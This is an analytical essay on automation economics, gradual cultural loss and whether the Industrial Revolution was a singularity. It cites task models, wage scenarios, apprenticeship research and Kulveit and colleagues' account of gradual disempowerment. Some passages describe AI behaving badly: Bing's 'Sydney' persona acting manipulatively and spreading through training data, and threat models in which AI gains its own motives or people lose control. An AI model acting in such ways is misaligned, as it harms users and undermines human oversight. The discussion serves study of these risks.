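Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks. Suppose ten people make chairs, and the work consists of ten tasks that each take a tenth of their time. Machines take over nine of the tasks and do them almost instantly at almost no cost. All ten people can now spend the whole day on the remaining task, fitting the legs. They fit ten times as many legs as before, so the workshop can produce at most ten times as many chairs. Improving the machines for the other nine tasks would not increase output further.

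If machines do 90% of the work in an economy with a fixed workforce, each remaining task can get ten times as much labour, so output can rise at most tenfold. At 99%, the limit is a hundredfold. The limit disappears only at 100%, when production no longer depends on human labour.

Trammell and Korinek review a more general version of this model, in which output is

Y = [b(K/b)^ρ + (1−b)(L/(1−b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

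Here b is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is the quantity of machines and L is the number of workers. ρ is negative and reflects how easily the economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. With unlimited machines, the first term in the brackets vanishes and only labour limits output. Output can then be at most (1/(1−b))^(1/(1−ε)) times what it would be without automation, where ε = 1/(1−ρ) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the chair workshop ε is zero, because extra seats cannot replace a missing leg, but it is higher in a whole economy, which has more flexibility.

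| Share of work that machines do | Highest possible output if tasks cannot replace one another (ε = 0) | Highest possible output with some flexibility (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times today's | 4 times today's |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| 100% | No limit from labour | No limit from labour |

In the strictest case, where no task can substitute for another, raising the share of automated tasks from 98% to 99% doubles the limit on output, just as raising it from zero to 50% does, because both steps halve the share left to people. If engineers automated the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and there were enough machines, output would grow at a steady exponential rate. Automation can therefore continue for a very long time without explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek describe automation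 as the process behind centuries of rising wages.

Automating most work is very different from automating all of it. Machines could do 90% of what people do today while nearly everyone still had a job doing the other 10%. This would be an automation singularity if the machines also did most of the work of automating, but it would not be Chace's economic singularity.

Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he considers this gap the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he asks what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of the work behind scientific and technological progress. It might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but fail to get regulatory clearance. The remaining 1% could then hold back everything else. He adds that experts who forecast when AI will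 outperform people at every task may be picturing slightly less capable AI, which could have a far smaller effect.

Karnofsky largely accepts the objection, but replies that automating a fairly small set of activities might be enough. If AI systems could make better and better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, then energy, materials and computing power could explode even if people still did many other jobs. A comment on the post *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* similarly describes a self-reproducing factory as a greatly simplified economy, which can leave out anything it does not need, such as pianos and piano teachers. Karnofsky acknowledges that he has not shown in detail how even the smaller set of activities could run without human bottlenecks.

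He also worries more about explosive growth than about large changes. At 2% a year, a hundredfold increase in output takes about 230 years. An economy that grew that much in twenty years would be unrecognisable, even if growth then slowed.

The limits in the table are not completely fixed, because new discoveries can make people more productive at the tasks they still do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, includes a model in which machines gradually take over research as well as production, and growth becomes explosive once automation passes a threshold. Automating production alone can have this effect if it goes far enough, since it allows capital to accumulate.

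Automation might also remove its own bottlenecks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models the share of work left to people as L/(K × D^η), where L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines, D is the stock of data and η measures how much data helps with automation. Data grows at a rate of L divided by that share. As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the rest and generate data about them faster, so machines learn those tasks sooner. If people keep investing in machines, the share reaches zero on a particular date, when data and output become infinite. That is physically impossible, but the feedback loop could be real. It works only for tasks that machines can learn from data, so it would not remove a legal requirement for a doctor's signature.

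### Wages before and after the last task

While people still fit the legs in the chair workshop, automation benefits them because they are the only scarce input. In a competitive market, their pay could rise almost as much as output. Once a machine can fit legs too, no employer has to pay a worker more than the machine costs. If the machine does a day's fitting for $5, the daily wage falls to about $5, even though the workshop is richer than ever. Economic models of this kind usually show very low pay rather than unemployment, but the difference may not matter much, because people would stop looking for work if nobody could live on the wage. The result would resemble Chace's economic singularity.

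When Korinek and Suh fitted a similar model to economic data, wages in the model rose at first and then fell, settling at a low level once machines and people were interchangeable. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust but not the fall, because the same data are consistent with different assumptions about how productive people would be after full automation, and those assumptions imply different wages.

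The rise is also an average. In the workshop, anyone can learn to fit legs, but a translator whose work disappears may not be able to become a surgeon. If the remaining tasks require skills that displaced workers can't acquire, the gains go to people who already have those skills. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI will change the value of different kinds of expertise as well as eliminate jobs, and that it is very hard to predict which occupations will do well. Their scenarios range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labour.

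Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If output grew a thousandfold while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 0.6%, wages would still be ten times higher. But automation can also reduce wages. If building robots becomes more profitable than buying tools for workers, owners of capital will buy fewer tools, and each worker will produce less. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, wages fall unless production with workers improves quickly enough to make up for this loss. If equipment earns a third of the income from such production, its productivity has to improve more than half as fast as robots do.

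They summarise the long-run possibilities as follows, on the assumption that inventors turn their attention from making workers more productive to improving machines.

| Once machines have automated production | Economic growth | Labour's share of income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rise faster and faster |
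| Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Stagnate |
| Machines are imperfect substitutes, and natural resources are limited | Rises to a higher rate | Falls towards zero | Could rise or fall |
| Machines are perfect substitutes, and natural resources are limited | Rises to a higher rate | Falls towards zero | Fall towards zero |
| Machines can replace people in making machines, but consumer goods still need a steady contribution from labour | Keeps accelerating | Does not collapse | Rise faster and faster |

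The last case depends on a very particular balance between people and machines in making consumer goods, and Trammell and Korinek don't consider it likely. But some demand for human work could survive full automation. They cite Korinek's suggestion that customers may still want a person for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, and that people may be needed to decide what values AI should follow. Economic theory cannot predict how much this work would pay.

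### Machines that build machines

The explosive growth in these models comes mainly from robots that build more robots. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would almost certainly raise growth dramatically, even if technology kept advancing at its present rate.

They are less sure about automating research alone, which is the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. For the economy as a whole, they cite an estimate of about one third for r, the ratio of research returns, well below the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. At that value, automating research but not production would allow a temporary burst of rapid progress but not an explosion. The ratio may be higher for research done by AI. If machines also took over production, growth could accelerate even with poor returns to research, because more output would pay for more machines and research.

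Natural resources would slow this process, but perhaps not by much, since they now account for less than 5% of income. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1% a year and capital receives a third of income, growth is 1.5% a year. If automation raises capital's share to 95%, growth rises to 20%. Resources could eventually become a much tighter limit, but Trammell and Korinek think a long period of rapid growth would come first.

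The speed of physical production is a more immediate constraint. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* points out that manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

Before machines can do most physical work, AI might take over the thinking and direct human workers. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, because each worker would be about twice as productive, organisations would run about three times as well, and about twice as many people would do manual work. Daily life would probably change enormously, but many people would do more physical work than before.

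### The autofac scenario

The autofac scenario describes society after automation in more detail. It is named after "Autofac", a 1955 short story by Philip K. Dick about self-replicating factories that deliver an endless supply of consumer goods. In the scenario, AI becomes able to do almost all mental work within about three years, and almost all physical work one or two years later. Many successful companies need only one to three people, who set goals for the AI systems. Economic output doubles every one to three years.

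The scenario depends on AI having no motives of its own. Even very capable systems remain tools with no preference for staying switched on, so the economy still exists to satisfy human wants. People stay in nominal control and keep some kinds of work. Some own or direct businesses, and others do work whose value depends on a person doing it, such as therapy, nursing or art. Judges, police officers, politicians and military commanders remain because the state retains control over the use of force, and some professions persuade regulators to protect their jobs.

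Everyone else lives on regular payments from the state, which funds them by investing in private companies. Without these payments, the companies would lose their customers and governments might face revolution. Even the poorest people live in luxury by historical standards, but they feel poor because others are trillionaires. This arrangement lasts perhaps five to ten years, until someone builds AI with its own motivation and the future becomes much more dangerous.

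The scenario is useful because it shows a society that has automated most of its work without a takeover or a general machine mind. But it is an informal sketch, and some of its numbers look optimistic. *The Industrial Explosion* reports that the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so manufacturing would have to change very sharply for the whole economy to double every year or two. The people who direct the machines could also become a bottleneck. If their work amounted to 1% of present-day labour, the strictest version of the task model would limit output to a hundred times today's. An economy that doubled every two years would reach that limit in about 13 years, and the autofac period should be over by then.

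Its political assumptions are more doubtful. People keep control in the scenario because machines have no desires, but a few owners could direct the machines to serve their own. Ordinary consumers would depend on payments that those owners or the state could reduce. Chace makes a similar case for optimism in the Forbes article, arguing that oligarchs who let everyone else starve would have no customers. This is a weak safeguard, because oligarchs whose machines can make everything they need would not need customers.

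### How far automation has gone

Economic statistics do not yet show anything like an automation singularity. In mid-2026 the world's largest economies were close to full employment. Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear as machines become able to replace labour throughout the economy, including faster growth, a rapidly rising share of investment in information technology and a large shift of income towards capital. According to Trammell and Korinek, he did not find them, and an update with data up to 2025 led to the same conclusion. They also report little sign of explosive growth in the industries that supply robots and computer equipment. They cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found that language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains.

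These findings are more reliable as a description than as a forecast. If Chace is right about the avalanche, employment would stay high until shortly before it collapsed. Trammell and Korinek similarly argue that an explosion starting in research would give very little warning in ordinary economic data. But almost any period of normal employment would fit such theories, so normal employment is not evidence for them.

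Automation has gone furthest in software, which illustrates the difference between a task and a job. In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. In May 2026 the share at his own company was still only somewhere above 80%, so the shift he predicted was happening more slowly than he expected. But writing code is only part of a programmer's work. If it took up half of their time, automating 80% of it would remove 40% of the work and raise output at most 1.7-fold, unless AI also sped up the rest. That figure is within the range that technical workers reported to METR.

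Office work followed a similar pattern even with older technology. According to an Infosys article that draws on a 2019 survey, most organisations had automated at most 60% to 70% of their well-defined, repetitive processes. The rest involved exceptions that needed more complex thinking or a person to step in. In the strict task model, automation on that scale would allow output to rise by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.3. Today's AI systems can handle many more exceptions, but people are still employed to deal with the ones they can't.

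The automation of physical work has much further to go. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* considers today's humanoid robots nowhere near as good as people at handling objects. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is mostly physics, but picking something up without crushing it is harder because it takes exactly the right amount of force. Much of the work that keeps a society going depends on human hands, which have many touch sensors and can move very precisely.

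## The singularity as the slow loss of a familiar culture

A trade can change a great deal before any machine is dexterous enough to do it. Apprentices who wanted to know why a boiler kept cutting out used to ask an older colleague. Now they can ask an AI system, though a person still has to fit the new part. If most apprentices came to prefer asking the AI, people might stop learning the trade from one another while still doing all the physical work. Small changes like this one across thousands of practices could end human affairs "as we know them", which is what Ulam said would follow a singularity.

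### The argument and its premises

Several writers have made parts of the argument. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A familiar culture lives largely in practices such as work, apprenticeship, making things, teaching, care and courtship. People have kept these going partly because they needed one another.
2. Automation removes much of that need.
3. Practices that people no longer need lapse or change. If automation is fast enough, this happens faster than a generation can learn the practices and pass them on.
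4. The loss consists of many small changes, so no single event marks it.
5. A generation could therefore lose most of the culture it knows without an intelligence explosion or a takeover, and without being able to say when it happened.

Evidence could support or undermine most of these steps, and it is mixed on whether practices depend on need. People still ride horses although cars are faster, and they still play chess although computers play it far better. But these practices survive mainly as pastimes, and a practice can survive that way while dropping out of the culture that most people share. A child can now grow up without knowing anyone who can harness a horse, which would have been odd in a farming village in 1900.

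Whether automation removes the need for people is also a factual question, and the answer probably varies by activity. The argument looks strongest for paid work and weakest for courtship, in which people are usually seeking another person. The claim about speed compares how fast practices change with how long people take to learn and teach them. Researchers could in principle measure both if they first agreed on what counts as one practice.

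There is no single event partly because the loss is described as gradual, and no gradual change has an exact date. But the change might be sudden, and a collapse of employment like the one Chace expects would be hard to miss. By contrast, Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, points out that people hardly notice any more that they wake to an electric alarm and drink machine-made coffee from a machine-washed cup. He means this to be reassuring, but it also shows how much people can hand over to machines without remembering when they did it.

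Calling the outcome a singularity is a choice of words, and evidence can't settle it.

### Who calls it a singularity

The clearest use of "singularity" for the gradual process itself is in Jefferson Public Radio's magazine column *The Singularity Is Not Near—It’s Already Here*. In it, the technologist and teacher Scott Dewing compares humanity to a frog in slowly heating water. He thinks people are already living through the singularity, "one obsolete skill at a time". He borrows the term "future shock" from the futurist Alvin Toffler, who used it for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes too quickly. Dewing suggests that the deepest change may be cultural, as AI produces art, music and writing that people can't tell from human work.

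However, Dewing dates the singularity from the moment people created intelligence that could improve itself. That is close to Good's criterion, which the AI companies say they have not fully met. Dewing's examples are about lost skills and disorientation, which could happen even if AI never improved itself. The column supports using "singularity" for cultural loss, but it is a short opinion piece and doesn't develop a theory.

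Other writers describe the loss without calling it a singularity, or use "singularity" for something else. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%. In *the other side of the tidal wave* she explains why the outcomes without extinction distress her too. She expects AI to end or badly disrupt writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, and friendships in which people can be of use to one another. Even if nobody dies, she writes, "it still feels like everything is coming to an end". But she is thinking of superhuman AI, so she is not predicting that the culture would be lost before such AI arrives. Petr Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people's expectation of a technological singularity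 would cause.

### Why culture has mostly suited people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how the loss could happen. The title refers to people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. The paper is mainly about influence and doesn't call the process a singularity, but the mechanisms it describes would also make a culture unfamiliar.

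They argue that these large systems have broadly given people what they want for two reasons. People steer the systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, which gives governments and employers a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

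Their account of culture draws on the theory of cultural evolution, which treats ideas, practices and values as variants that compete and spread. Some, such as recipes, crafts and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread because they exploit psychological weaknesses or because someone forces people to take part. All of them have needed human hosts, so useful practices tended to spread along with the communities they helped to thrive. Harmful practices could spread too, but one that ruined its community usually disappeared when that community lost out to others.

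As an imagined example, a custom of bullying apprentices in boiler repair might last for generations, because people can put up with a lot. But if it drove every apprentice away, the trade would die out when the last repairers retired, and the custom would end with it. The harm is limited because the custom needs people to carry it on.

This protection was never strong. It works on whole communities, often slowly, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that harmful ideologies have flourished despite it. People also guide their culture deliberately through criticism, education and promoting certain values. But an ideology could do much more damage to people and still survive if AI systems could keep it going by themselves.

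### AI as maker, transmitter and selector

The printing press changed how culture spreads, and the video camera changed how people make it, but both were tools that people used. Kulveit and colleagues consider AI the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in every part of cultural evolution.

AI already makes songs, pictures, stories and essays, and it influences phrasing and style even when it only helps a human author. AI work doesn't have to be better than the best human work to spread widely, because it is cheap and can be tailored to each person. In boiler repair, for example, an AI system could write the training course and a new explanation for each apprentice. An older colleague might explain things better, but may be working elsewhere when the apprentice needs help.

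AI also passes culture on, as a conversation partner, tutor, therapist or companion. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can offer unlimited patience, affection and understanding at any hour, which most people can't easily get from others. An apprentice who has asked the same question three times has a reason to ask a machine the fourth time. The same applies to care and courtship, and some people already have AI romantic partners. As more people use AI in these ways, doing without it becomes harder because fewer people are available to talk to.

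Conversations matter because people work out what they believe by talking to others. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) treats the replacement of human conversation partners as the most profound of three kinds of cultural displacement. The other two are AI making more of the culture and AI choosing what reaches people.

AI affects this choice when it recommends, summarises or edits. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to favour material that AI systems can easily understand and pass on. A machine can easily handle a fault code or a written procedure, but the knack of hearing that a burner sounds wrong may never enter its records. After some years the trade might consist mainly of what machines could store, without anyone having decided to drop the rest.

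Their early example of such selection is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both became training data for later models. Models from other companies then produced the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm but may be an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. Sahoo goes further, saying that the training loop spread it, not humans. This contradicts his own account, in which users sought the character out and people published the stories. Sydney is better evidence that AI can store and revive a pattern than that culture can spread without human interest.

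The speed of change would be a separate danger even if AI selected only what people liked. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to test many more variants than people could, and so to find more addictive entertainment and more persuasive conspiracy theories. Societies have usually needed time to learn how to resist such things, as they did with spam and online radicalisation. Something more immediately appealing could also quickly replace practices that took centuries to balance competing interests. In the trade, repair methods might change every few months, so an experienced worker's advice would be out of date before an apprentice had learned to use it.

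This can happen while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that before workers compete with AI acting alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. Those teams can win by being more efficient, even if their work expresses different values. Suppose a repairer with an AI assistant can visit eight houses a day instead of five, and the assistant usually recommends a new boiler where an older repairer would have patched the existing one. Customers still deal with a person, but the trade's attitude to waste has changed.

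### What an apprentice pays with

Learning from an older colleague is easier to study than most practices, because economists can describe it as an exchange. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, the technology scholar Matt Beane imagines a twelve-year-old apprenticed to a master sculptor in Athens in 507 BC. The boy fetches timber, hauls marble all day and cleans up after everyone. His labour helps the workshop and puts him where he can watch the sculptor work.

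Employers have a reason not to train people in general skills, since a rival can hire the workers after they are trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, named after the economist Gary Becker's analysis of this difficulty, explains that firms get round it by giving juniors routine work that brings in money while they learn. A law firm can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI does the reviewing for almost nothing, juniors can no longer pay for their training this way.

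The economists Luis Garicano and Luis Rayo model this bargain and find two opposing effects, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). With AI, apprentices have to know more before they are worth anything to an employer, but fully trained people also become more productive. In the model, apprenticeship is certain to be worthwhile if a fully trained person using AI produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as AI alone. If AI could do £100 worth of work in an hour by itself, the trained person would have to produce more than about £272 worth. Below that ratio, the bargain might still work, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

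Rayo says that if the gap between floor and ceiling shrank across the whole workforce, society would start to lose knowledge instead of accumulating it. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo don't treat this as inevitable. Trainees could agree to lower pay for longer after they qualified, governments could subsidise them, or universities could teach them enough to start above the floor.

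Even if every young person still found a place, the skills they inherited could get worse. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) examines tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully put into words. He quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who thought such an art could be passed on "only by example from master to apprentice". In Ide's model, each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert.

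Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who takes on work needs four novices. The best quarter of experts then train all the novices. If machines take over half of the novices' tasks, each expert needs only two, so the best quarter can train only half of the novices. The other half find work with the next quarter of experts, who would previously have trained nobody. No novice is unemployed and output goes up at once, but the next generation of experts is less skilled than it would otherwise have been. Novices can't easily fix this by paying the best experts for a place, because they have no money and a lender can't repossess tacit knowledge if they fail to repay a loan.

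Ide allows for the opposite result. If automation saves experts so much supervision time that they can run more projects, the best ones may train more novices than before. He thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the less hopeful case better, though few researchers have tracked who learns from whom. In interviews at Anthropic, some engineers said they asked Claude questions they used to ask colleagues, and one regretted that junior staff asked for help less often.

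These models measure skill and output, so they leave out much of what is familiar about an apprenticeship. In Rayo's best case, young repairers start with advanced work and become more capable than their elders were. The trade can do very well economically and still become a different way of life, because the years of carrying someone's tools would be gone, along with whatever they taught about dealing with a worried customer.

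### How the economy and the state add to the drift

Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of income has gone to labour for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues use these figures to describe the economy as people producing things mainly for other people. If machines produced these things instead, most people would lose the income that lets them influence what companies make. Businesses that kept AI under close human supervision would also tend to lose to those that didn't, because AI can work without rest and companies can copy it cheaply.

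Some of the damage could happen before the machines exist. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A 16-year-old who expects robots to repair boilers may choose another career. If enough people do the same, the local college closes its course and repairers become scarce, which gives manufacturers more reason to build the robots. Believing the prediction can therefore help make it true, even if it was premature at first.

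Economic power also shapes culture more directly. Companies advertise, sponsor events and buy media outlets, and most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in AI. People's ideas of success tend to follow wealth too. If skilled manual work no longer paid, parents might stop being proud of a child who took it up.

Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits with one that lives on oil, which can give its citizens less attention. A state living on AI profits would have less reason to fund training in boiler repair, or in anything else that machines could do. Governments also decide what schools teach and which arts receive public money. AI could weaken resistance by replacing police and soldiers who might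 have refused an order, and by helping a state stop protests before they grew.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to correct one another, because influence can work in either direction, as when tobacco companies used their money to sway both politicians and public attitudes. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state supported everyone after their wages had gone, people would depend on the state just when it depended less on them. Boiler apprenticeships kept alive by state funding would last only as long as officials chose to continue it.

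This could happen without AI systems having ambitions or conspiring, but only if people lose deliberate control as they become less necessary, which is the most disputable step. Most societies support retired people, and retired people still vote. But they live among workers whom the state and employers need, and many voters expect to retire one day, so their position doesn't show what would happen if almost nobody was needed. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence, limiting AI's role and strengthening democratic institutions. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

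They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, human culture might flourish and still become marginal. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose members now make more elaborate traditional art, share knowledge more widely and have stronger ties between tribes, but have little influence in the surrounding states. The comparison illustrates the outcome well but is less useful for explaining how it would come about, because those cultures lost their position largely through conquest and government policy, not gradual competition.

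In the absolute case, machines might make culture mainly for other machines, and people might no longer understand or benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues think competition for land and energy could then threaten human survival. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) likewise sees unemployment and extinction as basically one issue. The argument about familiar culture doesn't depend on these dangers, because a way of life could disappear even if everyone were safe and well fed.

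### How quickly a culture could turn over

The figures below are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose a person is born into a fixed set of everyday practices, and each year new practices replace a constant share r of those that survive. After t years, the share of the original practices that remains is (1 − r)^t.

| Practices replaced each year | Left at age 20 | Left at age 40 | Left at age 70 | Time until half have gone |
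|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 49% | 69 years |
| 2% | 67% | 45% | 24% | 34 years |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 3% | 14 years |

If a culture loses 1% of its remaining practices each year, about half last a lifetime, and grandparents still have a good deal to teach. At 5%, half are gone in 14 years and almost all by old age. Someone who learns a practice at 20 and hopes to teach it at 50 has a 74% chance of finding it still in use at the lower rate, but only 21% at the higher one. In both cases the decline is smooth. More practices disappear in the first year than in any other, and no later date clearly marks the end of the culture.

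The result depends heavily on the assumption that every practice is equally fragile. If half of them never changed and the other half turned over at 10% a year, the loss in the first year would still be 5%, but half of the original practices would remain after 70 years instead of 3%. Shared meals and funerals may well be much more durable than ways of paying a bill. A simple count also gives a change in how people pay bills the same weight as a change in how they hold funerals. To know whether a culture was disappearing, researchers would need to know which practices were changing, not just the average rate.

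### Four different losses

People who worry about AI and culture often run several losses together. Each of them can occur without at least some of the others.

| Loss | What it means | In boiler repair |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | People no longer recognise a practice or know how to take part in it | Older repairers find the way young ones learn strange |
| Human authorship | People no longer create the practice or its products | AI systems devise the methods and write the lessons |
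| Human influence | People can no longer change the direction in which the practice develops | Customers and repairers want boilers that people can mend, but have no means of getting them |
| Value | Something good has gone, and nothing as good has replaced it | Repairs get worse, or the work becomes lonelier |

If the four steps of the argument are true, they establish a loss of familiarity but not a loss of authorship, because people might invent the new practices themselves. Young repairers could develop ways of working with AI that baffle their elders, as young people have often done with new tools. To establish a loss of authorship, the argument also needs the premise that AI will create most of what replaces the old culture. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to create some of it, such as low cost, but they don't say how much.

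Creating cultural works also doesn't guarantee influence over which ones spread. Human musicians might write every song while AI systems decided which ones people heard, or AI might write the songs while human editors and audiences kept firm control over what spread. Sahoo proposes an index of human cultural influence that would score production, selection, participation and diversity separately, then combine the scores in a weighted average. With equal weights, a society that scored 0.9 for production and 0.1 for selection would get the same total as one with those scores reversed, if the other two scores matched. The separate scores would therefore be more informative than the total.

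People would lose influence only if Kulveit and colleagues are also right that deliberate control fails once societies stop needing human participation. Even then, people might not suffer materially. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It counts the loss as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain that influence. A generation that had forgotten how to repair boilers could learn again from books or from the machines, as long as it could still choose to.

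A culture can lose value even while people go on making art. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which this happens because recommendation systems favour whatever holds attention, and values that support human welfare gradually drop out of view. People can also lose a familiar belief without any obvious loss of value, and this can be painful even if the belief was false. Noema's *The Five Stages Of AI Grief* compares the distress over AI with the shock of learning from Copernicus that the Earth is not at the centre of things.

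Sahoo argues that people may not notice a loss of cultural value, because culture shapes the preferences they judge it by. This is plausible across generations but too strong within one. Grace and the Anthropic engineers can compare the present with the past they remember, and some of them already miss that past. A repairer's granddaughter who has never spent a day in the van has no such memories to compare it with. She may be warm, well paid and content, and the argument so far doesn't establish whether she is worse off than he was.

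## Whether the Industrial Revolution was already such a change

A cotton weaver's granddaughter in a Victorian mill town was in much the same position as the repairer's granddaughter. Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* that the singularity has already happened, in upheavals like the one that ended the weavers' trade. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and writes that it was over by the end of 1918.

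The post is short and half joking, and Shalizi calls the idea a "semi-crank pet notion". He lists six things people expect of a future singularity and finds each one in the nineteenth century. At least two economists, Brad DeLong and J. W. Mason, have endorsed his conclusion.

### Shalizi's checklist

The first item on the list is technology that grows exponentially but so unpredictably that even geniuses can't see far ahead. David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, is a good test case. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) describe how workers who lost their jobs to spinning machines in the 1770s soon found work in weaving, which led many economists to expect that machinery would always displace workers this painlessly. In 1819 Ricardo told Parliament that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he published a retraction, probably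 because he had seen what was happening to the weavers. Railways still seemed far-fetched when he was writing, but the Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830.

Total output was easier to foresee than the fate of any one trade. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a growth model to data up to 1900. It predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the actual figure was 37-fold. But he had chosen this type of model after seeing the whole data series, and another model he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth.

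Shalizi's case is strongest on the next item, a massive, disorienting change in human life, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, the economic historian DeLong (2013) points out that before about 1800 an economy looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning. Since then the daily rhythm of even the oldest professions has become "almost unrecognizable". Most people used to farm, herd, spin, weave, dig or build. In the richest cities few still do, and those few mostly control machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research and manage one another. Home life has changed as much, because nobody there need go short of food, clothing or shelter. However, DeLong is describing the world of 2013, so part of this change happened after Shalizi's end date. He also estimates that at least a quarter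 of humanity still lived much as people did before industry.

Shalizi's claim that the period annihilated the old constraints of space and time is about half right as of 1918. From 1866 a telegraph cable carried messages across the Atlantic in minutes, while a ship took more than a week. Travel and entertainment changed later for most people. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson, who also thinks the singularity is past, illustrates his view with changes during his mother's life, most of which came after 1918. She was born in a small Kentucky town where newspapers arrived once a week and the nearest city was an overnight steamboat trip away. By middle age she could fly to New York in three hours, and shortly before she died she took a telephone call from Thailand.

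The fusion of humanity and machines is the weakest item. Nobody's brain or body merged with a machine in the way Kurzweil predicts, though factory workers did have to keep pace with machines, and the historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, wrote that a man who entered the mill fell in status to a "hand". Shalizi's word "embrace" also doesn't fit the weavers, who by Thompson's account stayed out of the mills until poverty forced them in.

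Shalizi also counts the market and modern bureaucracies as the vast, inhuman systems of calculation and control that people fear from AI. Mason, in *The Singularity Is Over*, agrees but would call the "self-regulating market system" "capital". The description fits in one respect, because no individual set cloth prices, and those prices could ruin a village. But much of the suffering came from decisions by identifiable people. Acemoglu and Johnson note that under a tenth of British men could vote before 1832. The government stopped workers from bargaining collectively, while factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire one another's former workers.

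The last item is these systems' drive to expand, and the cotton trade fits it well. Cotton grew from about 1% of Britain's economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% by 1811–13. The American crop that supplied the mills grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821, as planters forcibly moved enslaved people across the Deep South. But this expansion didn't stop in 1918, and a reader of Mason's post objected that China and other countries were still industrialising.

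Most of the list is therefore better supported than the date. Shalizi gives no argument for 1918, and DeLong divides the change into two stages, 1750–1870 and 1870–2010. Economic growth figures give some support for an early end, since they suggest that the change had stopped speeding up by about 1918, though it continued.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson models two million years of economic history as a series of growth modes, periods in which output doubles at a fairly constant rate. He uses 54 estimates of world output, most of them DeLong's. The simpler of his two models is a sum of several exponential curves, and each mode begins when its curve becomes the largest.

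| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest | Growth over a 70-year life at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 0.02% |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 6% |
| An unnamed transition | 58 years | 1730 | 2.3-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 25-fold |

The last column, calculated from the doubling times, shows why a farmer in most centuries could expect the world to stay as it was. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson says the Industrial Revolution deserves the name "singularity" and treats the arrival of farming as an earlier one.

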